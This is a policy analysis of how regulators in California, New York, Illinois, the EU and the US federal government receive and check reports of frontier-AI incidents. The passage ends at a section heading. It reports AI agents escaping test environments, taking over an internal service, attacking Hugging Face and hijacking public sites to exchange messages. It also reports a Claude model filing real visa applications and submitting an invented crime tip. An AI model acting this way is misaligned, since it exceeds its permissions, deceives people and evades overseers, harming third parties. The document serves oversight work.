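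In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers: hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The company would assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier required particular safeguards. But OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers.

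OpenAI replied that it was "confident" that it complied. It said it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and that the newer framework explained how its practices fitted legal requirements. This defence is plausible for hacking, because OpenAI publicly gave Astra its highest risk rating, though the newer framework uses a different name for that rating. The defence is weak for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk, so OpenAI had nothing to publish in place of the missing tier.

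OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. That would help show that it followed its framework, but SB 53 also requires a summary of the results in the public report on each new model. The attorney general could settle most of the dispute by asking for the assessments and their dates. If the assessments do not exist, OpenAI has broken a promise that the law makes binding. OpenAI's statement that it complies is also subject to SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

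Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law, up to $1 million for each violation. He has announced no action over this complaint. In February, Fortune (2026) reported an earlier complaint by the Midas Project, which claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with a high hacking risk. Nobody has reported a penalty in that case either. Three maximum fines would cost OpenAI only $3 million, so publicity or a court order would probably put more pressure on the company.

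The complaint also shows a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies' choice of rules was "totally up to them" and that the law only made them follow through. A company that promises a detailed assessment can break the law by leaving it out, so companies can comply more easily by promising less. OpenAI could respond by deleting the tiers from its framework, as long as it published the change and a justification.

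Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law had no systematic way to verify compliance. This case arose as the advocacy group predicted, when the Midas Project found the gap by comparing public documents. The Midas Project cannot check the summaries on internal use in the same way, because they are confidential.

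### New York from January 2027

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act closer to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

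A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will receive the state's reports. Large developers must register by filing a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The office will publish annual reports from 2028. As in California, developers will also have to send confidential quarterly reports on the catastrophic risks of internal use. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could redact these reports and reuse them as public disclosures.

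New York's law differs most from California's in its reporting deadline. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they will have 24 hours, as in California.

If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July, three days after it connected the attack to its agents and two days after the public found out. The deadline would have made more difference for the takeover of the internal service on 5 July. That report would have been due on 8 July, after OpenAI had restarted the tests but three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. However, New York's definition of an incident also requires injury, catastrophe or deception,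 so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the takeover there.

New York's office may be able to clarify such questions because it has broad power to make rules. It could explain what counts as a deceptive technique and what a report must contain, though it could not replace the legislators' definition. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a much narrower power, to accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's office can also approve federal alternatives and will share enforcement with the state's attorney general.

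### Illinois and compulsory audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies annual independent audits as the act's main advance over the California and New York laws. The registration and whistleblower rules take effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

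Illinois developers will report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. According to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a technology reseller, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
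| Registration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year |

The audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company that crosses this threshold after 2027 gets 90 days before the duty begins, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer hires its own auditor, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the bill contained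 tests of independence, including limits on financial ties. Even with those limits, an auditor that hopes to be hired again has an incentive to be lenient.

Auditors must assess whether the developer follows its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group's description of the bill. The act also regulates access, record-keeping and publication, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An auditor who could read only policies could confirm that a company had an approval procedure, but would need logs and interviews with the staff who ran a particular test to find out whether monitoring had been running during it.

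The public will receive a summary of each audit. MS Law Group wrote that regulators would get a redacted version, so the auditor may see evidence that the state does not. A good audit could still help regulators decide what to investigate. If the auditor reported that a company had tested models without its usual monitoring, for example, the attorney general could look into which tests those were.

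An auditor would easily have noticed the missing risk tiers in OpenAI's reports. It is less clear that an audit would have helped with the July breach. An annual audit might have come months after the attack ended, although one in early 2026 might have found that OpenAI's monitors did not cover all its tests. The audits also judge a company mainly against its own rules, so an auditor could give a clean report to a developer with a weak framework. Readers might mistake that report for a finding that the models are safe.

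An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also required annual audits, after a delay to let the small AI auditing industry grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Newsom signed a version without them. Illinois's 2028 start also gives the industry time to grow, though a developer with models as complex as OpenAI's may still find few qualified auditors who do not already work for it or a competitor.

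Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with who checks AI systems. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for the state to designate private organisations that could certify AI models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on such organisations, cites SB 813 together with Illinois's law. AB 1405 began as a proposal for a state register of AI auditors. Neither original proposal would have required developers to undergo annual audits. A register would make it easier to identify auditors with conflicts of interest, and certification could reward companies that submit to checks, but a developer with something to hide could choose not to apply for certification.

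Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws amount to one standard. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to work as a national standard, while Levi and colleagues describe a growing patchwork. A developer can write one framework for all three states, but it has to report the same incident to different agencies by different deadlines. It will probably follow the 72-hour deadline in all three, so California could receive reports earlier than its law requires. Federal legislation could still displace all three laws.

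### Whether the agencies can check what they receive

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check their claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a first step and argue that California still needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The decision on the July breach supports their conclusion about incident information.

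SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services little means of verifying what developers report. The office must review their incident reports, but nothing in the law lets it demand logs, question engineers, test a model or order a company to stop. A developer that learns more after its first report may send an amended one but does not have to. The attorney general has stronger powers and can seek evidence through an investigation or a lawsuit, but he needs a reason to suspect a violation, and a quarterly summary that omits the most worrying test result may not give him one.

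The office could still compare each quarterly summary with the last one and with the developer's public reports, then ask the company to explain any differences. If a summary described a model as closely monitored, and the company later disclosed an unmonitored test of the same model, the office could refer the contradiction to the attorney general. Singer and colleagues list the triage of incident reports among the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years. Triage requires staff who can tell an ordinary software fault from a new kind of failure in a model.

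California has begun to acquire some of that knowledge. Michael Chen, who helped write Carnegie's report while at Oxford, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies it oversees for experts. One specialist could read a quarterly summary critically, but reconstructing an attack is a much larger job, as METR and Redwood found after the July breach.

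New York's office is better placed to build such a team, because developers will fund the office and it can make rules about what they must send it. Its parent department's experience with banks should help it to examine records and question managers, but it will also need people who understand how models are trained and tested. Illinois relies more on private auditors, but its emergency agency and attorney general will still need enough technical knowledge to recognise a superficial audit, particularly if they see only a redacted copy.

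## The European Union's power to demand information

The European Union can demand more information from developers than state agencies in California, New York and Illinois can, since those agencies depend heavily on what developers decide to put in their reports. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over documents, answer questions and open a model for testing, and it can fine a company that refuses. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

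*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes enforcement as shared between the Commission and the member states. The strictest rules that the Commission's AI Office enforces apply to models "with systemic risk", which could contribute to large-scale harm such as chemical or biological attacks, cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. There is no revenue test, so a start-up has the same duties as OpenAI.

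### What the AI Office receives before a release

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing power well in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, but it does not have to include test results.

Developers must also keep technical documentation on the model's design, training process, data, computing power and energy use. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation also covers how the developer tested the model and the results. Developers send this documentation to the AI Office only if the office asks.

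A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed that year, and Meta refused.

| Document | Who provides it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the computing threshold | Every developer of such a model | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will |
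| Technical documentation | Every developer of such a model | On request; the developer must keep it up to date |
| Safety framework | Signatories of the Code | Complete within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release; sent within five business days of completion |
| Model report | Signatories of the Code | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report |

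The safety framework describes in general terms how the company assesses and reduces risks, much like the framework that California requires. The model report is more useful to an overseer because it deals with one model. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and when that conclusion would no longer hold, and must attach any reports by outside evaluators and a few randomly chosen examples of what the model did in each important test. An official can therefore compare the company's interpretation with at least some of the evidence, which is not possible with California's summaries.

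The AI Office may receive the full report only on the day of the release, or three weeks later, so it has little chance to object beforehand. The Act does not require the Office's approval for a release. Signatories must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with some exceptions, and sooner if they have reason to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds.

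### The Code's deadlines for incident reports

The Code sets four deadlines for a first report, depending on what the model's involvement led to. Each period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonably likely connection between the model and the harm is enough to start it.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
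| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report gives the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. The company also describes its response and recommends what the authorities should do. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. By then the company should have added an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns it has noticed, which can include near misses. It must keep its records for at least five years.

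This schedule largely addresses the Frontier Model Forum's objection to early deadlines, because the company can explain the cause in a later report. The required contents cover most of what an overseer needs after an incident, but the company does not have to show that it has tested its fix.

The Code's duties are more precise than the Act's. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes the relevant article of the Act, which requires developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure and violated rights. It does not mention cyberattacks, which the Code adds as a separate category. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that a break-in with no serious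 damage was not a serious incident.

A developer that does not sign the Code still has to report incidents that meet the Act's definition, and must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies with the Act. The Commission has warned such companies to expect more requests for information, since it will know less about how they work. It cannot fine a signatory merely for breaking the Code, but it could treat a missed five-day deadline as evidence of undue delay under the Act.

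### The power to ask for more

Four articles of the Act let the Commission go beyond what developers send on their own.

| Power | Condition for using it | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The information is necessary to assess compliance | Demand documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information it has received is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that can extend to source code |
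| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The measures are necessary and appropriate; to order safeguards, it also needs serious and substantiated concern from an evaluation | Require compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fines (Article 101) | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond | Fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

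A request has to state its purpose and legal basis, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that ignores a request receives another, and can be fined if it does not answer that one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company can also be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

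The AI Office can get leads from outside experts and businesses as well as developers. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to a dangerous model, and businesses that build products on a model can complain about its developer. But Mondaq lists the powers to inspect premises and interview people only for certain AI systems, such as a product built by the developer of its underlying model. When the office investigates a model itself, it can demand logs and access but may have to accept written answers from the company instead of questioning its engineers.

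Developers have had to comply with the rules on general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate developers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

Before August 2026, the Commission had to negotiate for access to models. In May, OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By late July, Anthropic had let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, examine Mythos, but was still discussing terms with the Commission. If such talks fail now, the Commission can demand access, provided it meets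 the conditions for an evaluation.

### What OpenAI told Brussels

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three weeks before these powers took effect, but OpenAI already had a duty to report serious incidents. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement, that OpenAI had notified the Commission. He praised the "good collaboration" between them but did not describe the notice.

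TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia* reported that EU officials later said OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public. If so, OpenAI told the EU within about a day of connecting the attack to its agents, well inside the Code's five-day limit. It took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion, which no law clearly required it to report. The European deadline may explain why OpenAI reported faster to the EU, though it also had more reason to hurry because that attack was already in the news.

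A prompt notice can still leave out a lot. Under the Code, OpenAI's reports should have described the chain of events that led to the attack on Hugging Face, including the takeover of OpenAI's internal package service on 5 July and arguably the warnings of May and June. The Commission has not said whether they did. If the takeover was a serious cybersecurity breach, a separate report would have been due by 10 July, the day before the attack began. OpenAI could argue that the takeover was not serious because it happened inside the company's own systems.

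OpenAI's handling of two related incidents suggests that the threshold is unclear. In the spring, its agents took over DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers, and made more than 15,000 edits while using it to exchange messages. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report about this, according to Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. Reuters had revealed the takeover a few days earlier, and Regnier did not say when the report arrived. He said an incident report could not be a mere formality and had to describe the planned measures precisely.

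Agents had also used RubyGems, a platform for sharing software, to communicate before the attack on Hugging Face. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on this incident, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The Commission could make this clearer by publishing examples of incidents that developers must report, including cases where agents misuse a website without doing lasting damage.

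METR and Redwood Research investigated the breach by invitation, but the rules did not oblige OpenAI to allow any independent investigation. GovAI points out that the EU also does not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident with other companies. Under Article 92, the Commission could have independent experts evaluate the models, but they would probably concentrate on what the models can do. To find out why the company's staff restarted the tests on 7 July, the Commission would have to rely mainly on requests for documents and written answers.

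### The first binding requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month of receiving them, although accounts differ on when and against whom. Mondaq dates the first formal requests to 29 August 2026, but that must be too late, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent them that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also reported them on the 26th. The Commission mentioned the requests again on 1 September, which may explain why some articles date them to September.

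More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, mostly because they had not published the required summary of their data or had not answered informal enquiries. Many reports gave this figure as the number of recipients, but a separate group received questions about safety and security, and the Commission has not published its size. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that this second group included some developers of the most advanced models, but not all, because officials had already been in close contact with some of them.

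The safety questions covered three subjects:

- how companies protect their models and data centres, including against theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations
- how they monitor a model's use after releasing it

Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had replied by 9 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission has not published the replies. The August questions were about companies' general practices, so a company could have answered them fully without listing its incidents.

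On 6 November the Commission therefore asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had been sending incident reports but that these did not give her a full picture. She said that officials had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

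There may have been another round of questions in between. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report from 14 October that the AI Office had questioned both companies about the summer's incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bloomberg also dates the questions about the incidents to October. Virkkunen mentioned only the August and November requests, so the October reports may refer to informal contacts or to the August requests.

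In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not announced a fine or an order to change a model. The information was useful enough for the Commission to consider a formal investigation, but it arrived months after the attacks, too late to help stop them.

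### Whether the Act covers tests and internal models

OpenAI notified the Commission, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

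Whether the exemption for testing before release applies depends largely on which models took part. The business association DIGITAL SME pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so the exemption is hard to apply to a July test of that model. It fits the unreleased model better. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside an isolated environment. Because the test involved both models, OpenAI had good reason to report the breach. A company whose agents escaped from a test of only unreleased models would have a stronger argument for not reporting it.

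Some of the people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could also get around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, instead of asking only whether OpenAI reported them. The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks that arise from a model's development, but this argument is easier to make against a company that later sells the model in Europe.

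The Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the EU market, and a model used only inside the company does not obviously meet that condition. Kwon and Casper suggest that the Act's rules on AI systems might still cover such a model. A company puts a system "into service" when it supplies the system for its own use, and an explanatory passage in the Act treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. Since a company usually has to connect a model to tools and data before employees can work with it, they expect this to bring most working internal models within the law.

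The same passage excludes some purely internal uses of ordinary models but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. That supports Kwon and Casper's reading. However, explanatory passages do not bind courts the way articles do, and the definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the EU. If only engineers in San Francisco used the model, a company could argue that it had not put anything into service in Europe. Its case would be weaker if staff in a European office used it too.

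Even if the Act applies, the AI Office would learn less about an internal model than about a released one. Signatories of the Code must consider risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release it. But the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market. Until then, officials may have a general safety framework, a notice that the model passed the computing threshold and perhaps an incident report. If the company accepts that it must send the notice, officials could use it as a reason to ask what the company is doing with the model.

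### Burden and secrecy

Meta refused to sign the Code, which it said created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that rules that slowed approvals or exposed trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. The concern about uncertainty has some merit, since OpenAI and the Commission do not seem to have shared an understanding of when agents' misuse of a website becomes a serious incident. The complaint about burden is weaker where the Code calls for documents that a careful developer would write anyway, such as its reasons for releasing a model.

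The Act contains fairly strong protections for companies' secrets. Officials must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, request only strictly necessary data, secure it, and delete it when they no longer need it. Developers send documents through EU SEND, a platform the European Commission set up to keep them confidential. The Commission has also said that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though it can still use the report to decide what to investigate.

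Confidentiality rules cannot prevent every leak. Bloomberg's sources disclosed the confidential plan for formal proceedings. That is much less damaging than a leak of source code, but companies will notice it. Officials also have secrets to protect. EFE reported that in the talks over Mythos, the Commission wanted to test the model without endangering essential infrastructure or letting Anthropic obtain sensitive information.

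These protections also mean the public has to take the Commission's word for what it receives. Regnier could call the cooperation over Hugging Face good without giving any detail that Hugging Face or anyone else could check. The Commission could publish the dates of incident reports and the kinds of harm involved without revealing how a model works. Victims and journalists could then tell it about any missing cases.

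The size of the office's staff may limit its oversight more than the law does. Of its 140 employees, 40 worked on AI safety in the spring of 2026, according to Agence Europe. The 60-member scientific panel and a scientific adviser from Oxford assist them. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself. Until those are ready, officials can demand access to a model but will find it harder to check a developer's test results independently.

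## The US federal government: from required reports to voluntary notice

The US government also required AI developers to report on their most powerful models under Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Federal officials have since relied mainly on what companies volunteer, although regulators and Congress can still demand information when they investigate.

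### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. One section lets officials collect information from companies about what American industry can produce. Wilfully refusing to provide it is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

The order covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold that California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was a thousand times lower, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Companies also had to report the location and power of very large computing clusters. Developers had to keep the government informed about:

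- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company had done to reduce the danger

Officials could therefore learn of a training run before it began, and of a model the company never released outside it. This avoided the difficulty Kwon and Casper see in later laws, under which officials must first find out that a model exists. However, the order set no deadline for reporting an incident.

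In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report, but it did not publish what they sent. That September the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report each quarter any covered training they were doing or planned to do within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau could ask for clarification within seven more days. It expected the rule to apply to no more than fifteen companies.

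The bureau never finished the rule. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order as a hindrance to innovation. Because the reporting duty rested on that order instead of a new statute, Trump could end it with a signature. Only voluntary agreements remained, under which developers let a small government testing centre examine their models. The centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

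### A voluntary review before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit models before release. Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) describes a clearinghouse through which companies can have the Defense Department scan their systems for software vulnerabilities. Emil Michael, the department's undersecretary for research and engineering, said companies whose models could be used as weapons might give the government 30 days to examine them. Officials could use that time to look for weaknesses in electricity grids or hospitals that such a model might exploit. Michael thought the companies had all agreed to this, and credited OpenAI, Google and "even Anthropic".

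Officials could learn a good deal from such a review about what a model can do to other people's computers, but it comes too late for them to learn much about the developer's precautions during training and testing. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from an internal test that included an unreleased model.

The companies were also unsure what the government expected of them. On 4 August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up the confusion. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the rules stayed secret and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. Secrecy also makes it hard for anyone outside the executive branch to tell whether a company has done what it agreed to.

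### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The Accord is voluntary and fits on one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four layers that the companies agreed to put in place:

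1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls, monitoring and detection.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

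OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees for safety. The auditor would be the larger change, because it would give directors a regular source of information other than management. How good that source is would depend on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor is entitled to see, and whether the government receives any of the results. The Accord leaves all three open.

According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies told officials on 3 December that they would form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026. They also said they would have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and would aim for the board committee to meet by then to review compliance. Each company will presumably choose its own auditor. An auditor hired in late December would have about a month to examine the company before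 that date, so the committee will probably rely largely on what managers tell it at its first meeting.

The government is not due to receive a copy of the auditor's report on any of these dates. Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, has suggested that auditors report to boards while officials can verify compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Officials would need a right of access to do this, which a voluntary promise to hire an auditor does not give them. The Accord suggests only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

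Crowell & Moring also points to a legal risk in the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits that accuse AI companies of coordinating to slow development. A company that wanted to share less with its competitors could cite those suits as a reason.

### Twenty visa applications

On 8 October, nine days after the signing, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August 2026. The department processed none of them, and an official said no system had been compromised.

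*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form, and that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted that. Anthropic's public report of 9 October did not name the agency, and the number of applications came from the State Department.

Anthropic had started searching its test transcripts in July. According to the extracts in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), it first searched hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and later tests where it had allowed access. It found no further incidents as serious as the break-ins it had disclosed that summer, so it widened the search to milder cases. Anthropic reported the May visa application more than four months after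 it was filed. The applications were harmless in themselves, but they show that a model can deal with a government without its developer's involvement, and that the developer may take months to notice.

The delay is easier to break down in another case from the same review. On 18 July, a Claude model came across a website that asked for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It invented a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it. A spam filter stopped the message before detectives saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Most of the delay came from Anthropic's monitoring, which took 72 days to find the submission. Notifying the police took another nine days, which New York's 72-hour deadline, had it applied, would have cut by about six.

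### The demand for immediate disclosure

Trump had announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Michael, Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Force must report to the president on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

It responded to Anthropic's disclosure the next day with a statement requiring companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repetition. PJ Media quotes the statement as saying, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes another line: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." But the statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, as Aydogan (2026) noted in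 *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Companies also could not easily tell what counted as an incident.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force asked Michael to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. He knows the companies well, but at least one of them may hesitate to send his department, the Pentagon, a frank account of its failures. Anthropic had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, the government labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

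A more precise document followed on 16 October from NIST, which sets technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, which helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

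This definition is much wider than California's. It would clearly have covered the incident OpenAI discovered on 5 July, in which its agents had taken control of an internal software service. A separate category covers near misses, which are events that create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions. This exclusion makes sense for studying why agents misbehave on their own, but investigators may not know at first whether an attacker was involved.

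The three agencies also want companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and look for root causes. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says that before a restart, operators should check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk. If OpenAI had made such checks before it restarted the tests after the takeover of 5 July, it might have found that its repairs did not work.

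Under the reporting practices, companies meet any existing legal duties, including those to CISA, and voluntarily give NIST and the NSA details of control incidents and near misses. They also contact the people affected and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible. Apart from the existing legal duties, none of this is mandatory.

### Whether the process exists and who could enforce it

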